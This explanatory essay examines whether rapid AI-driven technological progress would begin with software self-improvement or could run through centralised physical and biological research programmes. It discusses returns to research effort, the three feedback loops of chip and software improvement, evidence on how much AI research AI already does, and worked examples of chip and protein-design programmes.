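# Whether rapid AI-driven research must begin with software or could run through centralised physical and biological experiments

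## What the question is and the ideas needed to follow it

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some research work, especially writing code. Economists and AI researchers have begun to ask whether technology would advance much faster if AI could do all of it. In this debate, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to driving much faster technological progress than today's.

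A company that owned an AI system as capable as a good human researcher could run a great many copies of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the output of OpenAI's computers at about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a researcher's working day at roughly half a million. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a tenfold margin of error either way, if the new system costs about as much to run as today's. The question is what else has to happen before new medicines, materials and machines arrive several times faster. The copies could read, reason and write programs straight away, but they could not make a cell culture grow sooner, and they would start with the laboratories, chips and factories that already exist. Chan and colleagues take the prospect of a rapid speed-up in AI seriously, but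 they allow that even AI far above human level might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

From that starting point, AI could speed up technological progress in three ways. It could first improve its own software, then turn to everything else once it was far more capable. It could direct large, coordinated programmes of physical and biological experiments without first becoming much more capable. Or it could take over ordinary work across the economy, with the extra output paying for more machines, buildings and research.

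### What research works on, and where it speeds up

Arguments about these routes often conflate two distinctions. The first is between research on code and research on matter or living things. An experiment on code ends when the computation ends, whereas a physical or biological experiment needs samples, instruments and often time for something to grow or wear out. The second is between a speed-up inside a few directed programmes and one throughout the economy. "Centralised research" here means research directed by one or a few organisations under a single plan with shared data, even if the laboratories are in many places.

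| | A few directed programmes | The whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Code** | Software first: AI developers use their own systems to improve algorithms and training data | Thousands of firms each improve software for their own purposes |
| **Matter and living things** | Centralised physical research: AI plans and coordinates experiments in biology, materials or chip-making | Broad automation: AI and robots do ordinary work, and the proceeds build up capital |

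None of the three positions falls in the top right-hand cell. The distinction between columns is not new, as Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* has a section on local versus distributed explosions. Broad automation fits its cell only loosely, because it includes office work as well as factories, and most of that work is not research. That last point is the central claim of Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. They were arguing against a view they attribute to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AI will do most of its good through research in fields such as biology.

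Someone who doubts that software can improve itself for long can reject the top left-hand cell without concluding that rapid AI progress must involve the whole economy. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes an intermediate case in which AI takes over the thinking at a few semiconductor companies, such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. Existing factories then make better chips, which lead to better AI. No robot has to build anything, and shops, farms and hospitals can carry on as before. Erdil and Barnett move directly from the limits of software to AI working throughout the chip supply chain and probably well beyond it. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, objects that they skip this intermediate case.

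The objection is logically sound, but its practical importance depends on physical constraints. Researchers must test a new chip process physically, and Davidson and colleagues themselves expect that fitting new technology into factories and printing a stock of chips would take many months. A centralised biology programme would occupy the same middle ground, needing laboratories but not a transformed economy, unless the laboratories required more equipment than the existing economy could supply.

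### How effort becomes technology

Economists commonly treat research as a form of production that turns effort into better technology. Returns to that effort diminish because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results, and because the easier discoveries tend to come first. Chan and colleagues note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed more and more research labour to keep up the same rate of progress.

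A single number, the returns to research effort (r), measures how steep the decline is. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) defines r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. For research, the input is all the effort that has gone into a field and the output is the level of its technology. If a field that has had 100 researcher-years of effort receives another 100, its technology becomes twice as good when r is 1, four times as good when r is 2, and about 1.4 times as good when r is 0.5. Doubling cumulative effort again will take another 200 researcher-years.

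The value of r matters most when better technology means more researchers, as it would if AI were doing research to improve AI. Suppose ten AI researchers take ten years to supply the first extra 100 researcher-years, and their number then grows in proportion to the technology.

- With r at 1, there are now 20 of them, and the next 200 researcher-years again take ten years. Growth is steady.
- With r at 2, there are 40, and the work takes five years. Growth speeds up.
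- With r at 0.5, there are 14, and the work takes about fourteen years. Growth slows, although AI does all the research.

This simplifies, since the workforce would grow during each stage and not only at the end, but the dividing line at 1 survives in the full model. Chan and colleagues write that model as dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ. Here A is the quality of the software and E the amount of research labour; λ measures how much researchers add when more of them work at once, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI supplies all the labour, E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ exceeds β, or in other words if r, the ratio λ/β, exceeds 1. (Readers who turn to Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, will find the same letter r standing for the exponent 1+λ−β. Its threshold is also 1, but its values are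 not interchangeable with these.)

Averaging historical estimates from three areas of AI research, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before: 4.5 months, then 3.4, then 2.6. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. The calculation leaves out any shortage of chips or data. The value of λ is also odd, because a value above 1 implies that researchers working in parallel help one another more than they get in one another's way. Ord follows the usual practice of taking λ to be at most 1. Capping λ at 1 without changing β gives r = 0.99, just under the threshold, though a fresh estimate made under that cap would change β as well. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a related doubt about all models of this kind. Extra researchers help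 only as far as the work divides into useful parts that can be done at the same time and then combined, but the models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there are already.

### Productivity, capital and bottlenecks

Research is only one source of growth, and two terms from economics help separate it from the others. Growth in total factor productivity is growth in output that neither more labour nor more capital explains, and economists often interpret it as technology and better organisation. For example, a factory has 100 workers and 10 machines and makes 1,000 pumps a month. If someone finds a better way to arrange the work, and the same workers and machines make 1,050, total factor productivity has risen by 5%. If the owner instead buys ten more machines, each worker has more equipment to work with, which is called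 capital deepening. A common rule of thumb is that 1% more capital yields about 0.3% more output, so the factory would make about 1,230 pumps without any new discovery.

Research mainly raises total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The case for broad automation relies on capital deepening, an increase in capital per worker, to which Epoch AI attributes about half the growth in US output per worker since 1988. Buying more microscopes and sequencing machines for each scientist is also capital deepening, so an assessment of a physical research programme has to consider capital.

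How much a million extra AI researchers would help a laboratory with a fixed stock of instruments depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Gas and electric heating are close substitutes, but telescopes and astronomers are complements, so a hundred more astronomers using the same telescope will not see a hundred times as much. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits output no matter how much of the other is available.

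In a programme where thinking and experiments matter equally at the outset and the experiments stay fixed, an elasticity of exactly 1 means that ten times as much thinking raises output about 3.2 times, a hundred times as much raises it tenfold, and there is no ceiling. At 0.7, the same increases raise output about 2.4 and 3.7 times, and no amount of thinking can raise it much more than fivefold. Epoch AI uses 0.7 to argue that a speed-up in software alone would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. However, that figure is an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and Epoch AI concedes that nobody has a good estimate for AI research. There is also no reason to expect a single answer for all of science. Jones (2025) models the effect of AI on fields from cancer drugs to software design as depending on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive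 it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

### One rise in pace, or a pace that keeps rising

In the example with the elasticity of 1, ten times as much thinking made research 3.2 times as fast. This speed-up happens once, and the programme then continues at its new speed or slows as discoveries get harder. The pace can keep rising only if the results are used to improve the researchers or increase their number.

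A better chip improves AI directly, because it lets the same AI run in more copies or lets its makers train a more capable one. A cure for a disease can improve AI only indirectly, if the company that sells it spends the income on chips and laboratories. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model both channels together. They describe a technological loop, in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth accelerates without limit if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

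So centralised physical research could make new technologies arrive several times faster without compounding. Ten times as many new treatments a year would be an enormous change even if the rate never rose further. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill similarly allow that AI progress could count as an intelligence explosion if it became much faster when AI replaced human researchers and then accelerated no further.

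Compounding progress in software does not necessarily spread to the rest of technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the narrow abilities that help AI to improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output, and shows that the narrow ones could accelerate while the broad ones did not. It also describes "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls. For example, if two necessary processes each use half of the computing power and AI makes one of them need almost none, overall efficiency nearly doubles and then stops rising until something speeds up the other. Even a strong feedback loop eventually meets physical limits, so Forethought draws accelerating growth as the early part of an S-shaped curve.

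### Good's argument

The idea that AI could set off such a loop goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Cunningham and colleagues disagree that this is certain, because diminishing returns or a bottleneck could stop the process even after AI had taken over all the research.

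Good was not thinking mainly of software. In the 1965 paper, Good expected vast artificial neural circuitry, possibly linked by miniature radio transmitters, and described a machine improving itself "by acquiring new equipment". Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had imagined people asking a machine to design a larger and far more economical successor. The explosion in that earlier paper was in science as a whole, with medicine among the fields making giant strides every month. Some of the first mathematical models dealt only with hardware. Ord cites models by Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around the turn of the century, in which AI labour sped up Moore's Law, the long-running exponential improvement in computer chips.

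Later accounts put less weight on equipment. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restates the argument as each generation of machines creating more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky, whom Cunningham and colleagues credit with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement", treats it as a matter of reinvesting cognition. By 2025 Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill were calling the software loop the "classic" scenario. The wording of the 1965 argument probably encouraged this focus on software, since it mentions design, an intellectual activity, but not the building and testing of what the machine designs. That omission is large for a jet engine or a drug but much smaller for an algorithm. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software partly because an improved AI system can go back to work on research almost at once, while better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction.

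## The case that software comes first

An AI developer could improve its software without buying a chip or building a laboratory. This is central to Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argue that AI might not need better hardware to keep improving itself, because better algorithms, training methods and data can make it far more capable on existing chips. They were responding to sceptics, who had usually asked whether AI could design and manufacture better hardware fast enough. To isolate the effect of software, they suppose that the stock of chips stops growing once AI can do all AI research, although they expect it would keep growing in reality. Davidson also worked on the other Forethought studies behind this view, and both he and Eth are among Chan's co-authors, so agreement between these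 works is not independent confirmation.

### One turn of the software loop

In the software feedback loop, AI improves AI algorithms and training data, and the better AI then improves them further on the same chips. The loop can start quickly because training a leading model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. When training ends, the chips used for it can run a very large number of copies.

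The developer sets a large share of these copies to work on AI research. They propose changes to the algorithms, write the code, run experiments and study the results. Some changes let the same chips run more copies. Others make training more efficient, so the developer can train a more capable model without more hardware. The new model then takes over the research, and the next round begins with more copies or more capable ones.

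The first AI able to do all this might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to reduce the computation needed soon afterwards.

Each round is shorter than the last only if r is above 1. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with imaginary research papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling needs three papers, which the two write in a month and a half. The one after that needs four and a half, which four researchers finish in just over a month. Each doubling takes 50% more work than the one before and 25% less time, which corresponds to an r of about 1.7.

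This example leaves out the time needed to train each new model, currently about three months for a leading one. Ord shows that growth cannot run away towards infinity unless the time each loop takes falls towards zero. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers would use part of each gain to train models faster. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could train a model in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for making it larger. Developers can also improve a finished model by fine-tuning it (a shorter round of further training) or giving it better tools. Nobody knows how much these methods can achieve, but making several years of progress in one year would not require training time to approach zero.

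### Why software before chips and factories

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues compare the software loop with two others that also lead to better AI. In the chip technology feedback loop, AI designs better chips and chip-making processes. In the chip production feedback loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and more chips, and eventually do the mining and transport. The percentages below are the paper's rough estimates and leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

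| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone makes AI progress accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI developers | About three months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers, chip makers and their equipment suppliers | Many months to fit new technology into factories and produce enough chips | About 65% |
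| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% |

The slowest feedback loop, in which robots build more robots and factories, is also the most likely to compound. Twice as many robots can build twice as much, if raw materials allow, and any improvement in the robots then tends to make growth accelerate. The software-first view therefore expects the loop least likely to compound to come first, because it runs fastest.

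Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research before chip research, partly because AI research is wholly digital. AI developers can also generate the training data themselves and have direct access to their own staff's working methods. Chip researchers mostly work for other companies and pass on much of their skill through apprenticeship, so AI developers have little record of it to train on. Chip research also involves a wider range of tasks, and its experiments need physical equipment. Chip production also requires manual work throughout the supply chain, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

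Manufacturing delays would give software a head start even if AI took over both kinds of research on the same day. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year. In that time a developer could train four generations of models. This argument is stronger than the argument from data because it does not depend on predicting which jobs AI will learn first. But a head start matters only if the software loop achieves a great deal before it slows down.

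### The evidence on returns to research effort

No one can yet measure r for AI that does all its own research, so economists estimate it from the record of human researchers. They compare how fast research effort in a field grew with how much its software improved. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) did this for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and used existing estimates of software progress for the results. Chan and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r as 1.2 to 1.9, and took from the same work the values of λ and β used in the estimate of tenfold faster progress in 17 months.

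The uncertainty is large. The 90% range lies wholly above 1 only for language models, at 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two areas are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

Counting papers also misses ideas that cross from one field to another. Language models use "residual connections", a technique inspired largely by work in computer vision, but the vision papers do not count as effort on language models. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. With computing power given two-thirds of the weight, inputs grew a little over threefold a year while software efficiency grew about threefold, which puts r just below 1. This measure similarly leaves out research done elsewhere that OpenAI draws on.

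Computing power grew quickly throughout the period these data cover. Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction for a fixed stock of chips divides r by three, which brings all their estimates below 1.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) also allow for fixed chips in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* but arrive at 1.2. They start from an Epoch AI estimate for computer vision and adjust it step by step.

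| Consideration | Estimate of r after adjustment |
|---|---|
| Historical estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable AI, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Developers can also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Larger hardware no longer opens up new, easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software improves between now and 2030 | 1.2 |

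Davidson and Houlden then allow for their estimate of 1.2 being wrong by a factor of three either way, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The 1.2 matches the bottom of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates only by coincidence, since Ho and Whitfill's figure comes from historical data without these adjustments. The deductions for fixed chips are similar, with Davidson and Houlden dividing by about 2.4 and Ho and Whitfill by three. The larger difference is that Davidson and Houlden have already nearly tripled the starting figure to account for greater capability and improvements after training.

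Those increases are reasonable in direction, because AI progress has involved much more than running the same systems with less compute, but their size is mostly a matter of judgement. For the value of greater capability, small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden used 2. The evidence supports a value of r near the threshold but does not establish whether it is above or below.

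### Forethought's forecast

Davidson and Houlden then ask how much progress software alone could deliver. They imagine that a developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The developer's computing power stays fixed, and nobody pauses for safety checks or legal review. They measure progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year in recent years, and they attribute half of that progress to software.

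They give a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress at that recent pace would fit into one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. These figures come from running a model many times with random values for r, for the initial speed-up and for the distance to the limits of what software can do. They call the result a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

In Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work in parallel. In the example with papers, p was 1, since twice as many researchers wrote twice as many papers. Their central value is only 0.3, because researchers get in one another's way and have to share the same computing power. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, so progress accelerates only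 slightly, and it slows again as software approaches its limits.

The 60% figure therefore comes mainly from the initial speed-up, and it would be almost the same if the pace held steady afterwards. Since software accounts for half of progress, making three years of progress in one requires software to improve six times as fast as before. Davidson and Houlden expect fully automated research to speed up software progress initially by between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8, and they give about a 60% chance that the speed-up exceeds six.

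This makes the forecast less sensitive to the dispute over r, but more dependent on informed guesses about the jump. Five AI researchers estimated that AI would progress 2 to 20 times faster overall, which implies about a tenfold speed-up in software. A simple economic model gives a fifteenfold speed-up. It treats thinking and computing power as inputs with an elasticity of substitution of 1, so a shortage of chips slows progress but doesn't cap it. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easier improvements.

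Ten years of progress in one is more demanding, because the limits of software would have to be more than ten orders of magnitude away (a factor of ten billion) and returns would have to stay favourable until software came close to them. When Davidson and Houlden let AI's contribution build up gradually over five years and used correspondingly more generous values for r and the limits, the probability of ten years in one rose to 32%, while the probability of three years in one hardly changed. Adding the time needed to retrain models changed both figures by only a percentage point or two.

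### How much AI research AI already does

The forecast starts from full automation, which developers have not reached. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The figures come from measurements that Anthropic published in September.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

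In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. So although agents can finish some tasks of several days under human direction, they are still a long way from replacing a research department.

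Completing tasks does not necessarily speed up progress, since people may remain the bottleneck. The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

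Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by an acceleration factor near 1.3 or 3. The estimate from benchmark scores fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

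*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This matters for the software route because a company could also have doubled its pace by buying chips faster, which would have been little evidence of AI improving AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

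This supports the claim that AI can speed up AI research well before it can do all of that research. It does not show whether the loop could sustain itself, because Anthropic still has human researchers and a growing supply of chips. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are still too small to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

### Probably first, but not necessarily

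The claim that software will probably come first is a forecast about which work AI will learn soonest and which feedback loop will run fastest. It is weaker than the claim that software must come first, which would mean that no other research could speed up greatly until software improvements had taken AI well past human ability. Davidson, Eth and their colleagues defend the forecast. Davidson and colleagues write that the three loops could in principle occur in any order, and that the chip loops could still drive an intelligence explosion if the software loop proved too weak. Eth and Davidson call a software-driven explosion plausible, and say that nobody can be confident either way.

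Their argument would not support the stronger claim in any case. The three loops are all ways of making better AI, so the comparison leaves out programmes to cure a disease or find a new battery material. Davidson and colleagues reason that anyone trying to accelerate AI would begin with the improvements that have the shortest delays. A drug company with access to human-level AI has a different aim, and would have little reason to leave its laboratories idle while AI developers worked on their algorithms.

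The software-first view implies that the great acceleration in physical research comes later, directed by more capable AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) places progress in AI capabilities first, followed by a "technology explosion" and then an "industrial explosion" in physical production.

Davidson and Houlden suggest that six years' worth of progress could turn 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million superhuman ones thinking at 120 times human speed. If software delivered this progress within a year or two, laboratories that had waited would have lost little time and would get far better advice on which experiments to run.

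That last step depends on skill at AI research carrying over to laboratory science. Davidson and Houlden represent AI's capability with a single number, its ability at AI research, and infer that the resulting systems would be well beyond human level in many other fields. The inference is stronger for mathematics or programming, where a system can check its own answers quickly, than for biology, where Chan and colleagues warn that progress may depend on slower, noisier and costlier feedback from the real world. An AI system could become extremely good at designing algorithms and still need many of the same experiments as a human biologist to learn how a cell behaves.

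## The case for a route through centralised physical and biological research

The basic argument for the physical route is that if AI will need many centralised physical and biological experiments however good its software becomes, it could start on them as soon as it can plan them competently. No single work contains the full argument, but several writers defend parts of it, and most of them also expect rapid progress in software.

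### Who holds which part

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", or PASTA. This is AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Innovation currently depends on a human population that grows slowly, and such AI would remove that limit. Karnofsky argued that it could cause explosive progress even without an intelligence explosion, and even if it were no better than people at producing more such AI.

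That supports a route that does not wait for superhuman software, but it gives little support to central direction. Karnofsky expected the collection of AIs to grow out of many separate products, each with its own source of revenue, although he did picture "manager" AIs assigning work to specialised ones.

In a follow-up post, *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky called full automation the weakest part of the case. AI that did 99% of the work might speed up research far less than AI that did all of it, if the last 1% included running the experiments or getting permission for them. He conceded that he had not worked out how AI could do every step quickly. But the automation would not have to cover the whole economy. AI that kept improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes might be enough to make energy, materials and computing power grow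 explosively.

Amodei makes the most detailed claim about a laboratory science in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicts that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, a "compressed 21st century". Besides analysing data, the AI would work as a biologist, designing experiments and then either controlling laboratory robots or directing people as a senior scientist directs graduate students.

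Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries together drive more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks they depend more on ingenuity than on lengthy experiments, partly because the same few people often make more than one of them and many could have been made years earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used as a general gene-editing tool. He also notes that successful projects often began as small sidelines with little funding. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once, and Amodei guesses that it could make them at least ten times as often.

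This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it comes from a list of successes. An idea may seem obvious in hindsight, but there were once many alternatives that would have failed, and scientists may have needed experiments to tell them apart. Scientists who make repeated discoveries may owe some of those discoveries to better-equipped laboratories. Even the CRISPR delay was partly due to missing data, since biologists worked out the function of the bacterial sequences by matching them to virus genomes that took years to collect.

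Amodei also limits the claim, because biology needs more than intelligence. Clean data is scarce, and so is time, since cells grow at their own pace. Living systems are extremely complicated, clinical trials involve a lot of bureaucracy, and intelligence cannot change the laws of physics. Amodei therefore expects a tenfold speed-up and is very sceptical of getting a century's progress in a year.

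Davidson and colleagues use the term "AI-technology explosion" for the intermediate case, in which AI takes over chip research but people still run the factories. They think there is about a 75% chance that the software and chip technology feedback loops together would be strong enough to make progress accelerate, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. They also think the scenario has had too little attention.

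The Effective Altruism Forum reply criticised Epoch AI for skipping this case, but its author thinks it more likely than not that research on AI itself will matter most, and does not argue for putting physical research first.

### How a directed programme would work

Detailed plans for this route are hard to find. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that some discussion of AI's effects on technology uses economic measures such as GDP, which can be a poor guide to when a particular technology will arrive. But the proposals above fit together into a cycle.

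1. Many AI researchers review what is known about a problem and propose experiments, each with a prediction of the result.
2. Manager AIs remove duplicates, rank the remaining experiments by how much each would teach for its cost, and assign them to laboratories with the right equipment.
3. Technicians or robots carry out the experiments.
4. Every result, including the failures, goes into one data store with a record of the materials and methods.
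5. AI researchers analyse the results, correct their predictions and choose the next round.

The third step does not require robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes human labour directed by AI as the first stage of a large expansion in physical production, before robots run whole factories. A laboratory programme could begin the same way, using the technicians and instruments it already has.

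It is easier to run many projects through the cycle at once than to finish any one of them quickly. Suppose a discovery takes five two-month rounds of experiments. A hundred projects running side by side could produce a hundred discoveries after ten months, but none any earlier. Finishing sooner would require shorter rounds or fewer of them. Amodei suggests that AI could learn more from the first round and so aim the second at the key questions. If that cut the number of rounds from five to three, each discovery would take six months. Amodei's forecast relies on both running projects in parallel and needing fewer rounds. How far AI can shorten each round is a separate question.

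### What a single plan adds and what it may lose

The simplest gain from centralisation is less duplication. Suppose ten laboratories are searching 1,000 compounds for a useful one, and each can test 100. If they choose at random without consulting one another, together they will test about 650 different compounds. Under a single plan they would test all 1,000, about 50% more for the same work. The gain would be larger if the separate laboratories all favoured the same compounds.

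Sharing failed results also saves time. Scientists publish successes more readily than failures, so one laboratory can spend months repeating another's unsuccessful experiment. Failed results help train AI to predict outcomes, because a system trained only on successes cannot learn what distinguishes them from failures. A central plan could also assign a scarce instrument to the experiment that ten others depend on, even if the instrument belongs to a different team.

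None of this comes close to a tenfold speed-up. Once a programme has stopped duplicating work, avoiding duplication cannot speed it up further. Most of the acceleration Amodei expects would have to come from better ideas or many more experiments.

Central direction also makes it more likely that teams will all make the same mistake. If four teams take independent approaches, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. If all four rely on a single assumption that has a 30% chance of being right, the chance that any succeeds is at most 30%. Copies of one AI model would probably share blind spots, even if a manager gave them different tasks.

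In Amodei's own account, successful projects were often small and unfashionable, and a lack of support from the scientific community held back promising work, including that of an inventor of mRNA vaccines. A central planner who shared the field's doubts could have stopped such work altogether.

A planner may also lack knowledge that only the people in the laboratory have. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei's essay, McCarty quotes an example from Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse. Rodriques's laboratory took six months to discover that a project was failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket in a cell-culture well and interfering with an enzyme. A planner who saw only the recorded results could easily have blamed the enzyme or the theory.

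The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument against central planning of economies, that the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. Amodei suspects that such complexity calls for mostly decentralised management, but he also reports the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's counterargument that companies such as Walmart and Uber may now hold enough data to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. This counterargument is less reassuring for laboratories, because every purchase at Walmart is recorded digitally, while an oily film on a dish goes unrecorded unless someone notices it.

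A programme could reduce these losses by reserving some of its budget for teams that use different AI models and can ignore the main plan. It could also give technicians time to investigate anything odd. Both measures would give up some of the savings from coordination, but some duplication is worthwhile because, as McCarty points out, biologists often fail to reproduce even common experiments.

### A chip programme

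Suppose a programme aims to design a chip that does more computation for the same energy. AI researchers propose thousands of changes to the circuits and the manufacturing recipe, and simulations rule out most of them. Technicians at an existing factory try the rest on test wafers, discs of silicon that each hold many chips, varying the recipe from one wafer to the next. Instruments measure speed, wasted power and defects. The AI researchers then choose the combinations for the next batch, and when one works reliably, the factory starts mass-producing the chip.

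The results feed straight back into AI. Suppose AI developers own a million chips and the factories can make another million in a year. With the old design, the developers would finish the year with twice the computing power they started with. If the new chips are twice as powerful and go into production at the start of the year, the developers would finish with three times as much. They could then run 50% more copies of the same AI than with the old design, and some of those copies could work on the next chip.

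The delay depends on what has changed. Davidson and colleagues point out that a new chip design reaches production much sooner than an improvement from ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Factories have to install the new machines first. Discoveries in basic materials science sometimes take much longer to reach a chip.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm, and about a millionfold in total before chips approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. These figures don't indicate how quickly researchers could achieve those improvements.

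Chip research is clearly physical, but it would be difficult to centralise. The companies in the chip supply chain are spread across the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and they have commercial reasons to keep their manufacturing data secret. Each could automate its own research without joining a common plan. An AI-technology explosion could also happen that way, so the case for it does not depend on the benefits of a shared data store.

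### A biology programme

Suppose the aim is a protein that neutralises a virus. AI researchers design 10,000 candidates. For each one, a supplier makes a strand of DNA that encodes the protein, technicians insert the DNA into living cells, and the cells produce the protein. The technicians then purify it and test whether it sticks to the virus.

According to McCarty, a protein with 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters of DNA, at about ten cents a letter, so the DNA for a round of 10,000 such proteins would cost about $3 million. Copying DNA and inserting it into cells takes up to a week, and more AI researchers would not shorten that. McCarty also reports the scientist Adam Marblestone's suggestion to industrialise the purification and testing of proteins "in a more centralized way". In such a shared facility, thousands of failed designs from the first round would help the AI researchers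 choose better ones for the second.

After several rounds the programme might have a promising medicine, which would still need animal and human trials. Unlike the chip programme, this one would not have made its AI researchers more capable or more numerous.

Biology has its own feedback loop. A better way to measure what happens inside a cell makes many later experiments more informative, which is why Amodei gives such weight to new tools. This loop could accelerate biology for a time without improving AI. Biology might one day contribute to AI hardware as well. McCarty mentions that the biochemist David Baker's team has designed proteins that start the growth of crystals of zinc oxide, a semiconductor, though this is still very far from a working AI chip.

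### Engineered organisms as a workforce

A much more speculative argument is that biology could directly expand physical production. In comment threads on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI, one participant proposes that AI could design living robots to do physical work. Few people hold this view, and its proponent raises it only as a possibility if software fails to take off. Otherwise, the proponent expects software to produce superintelligence on existing chips.

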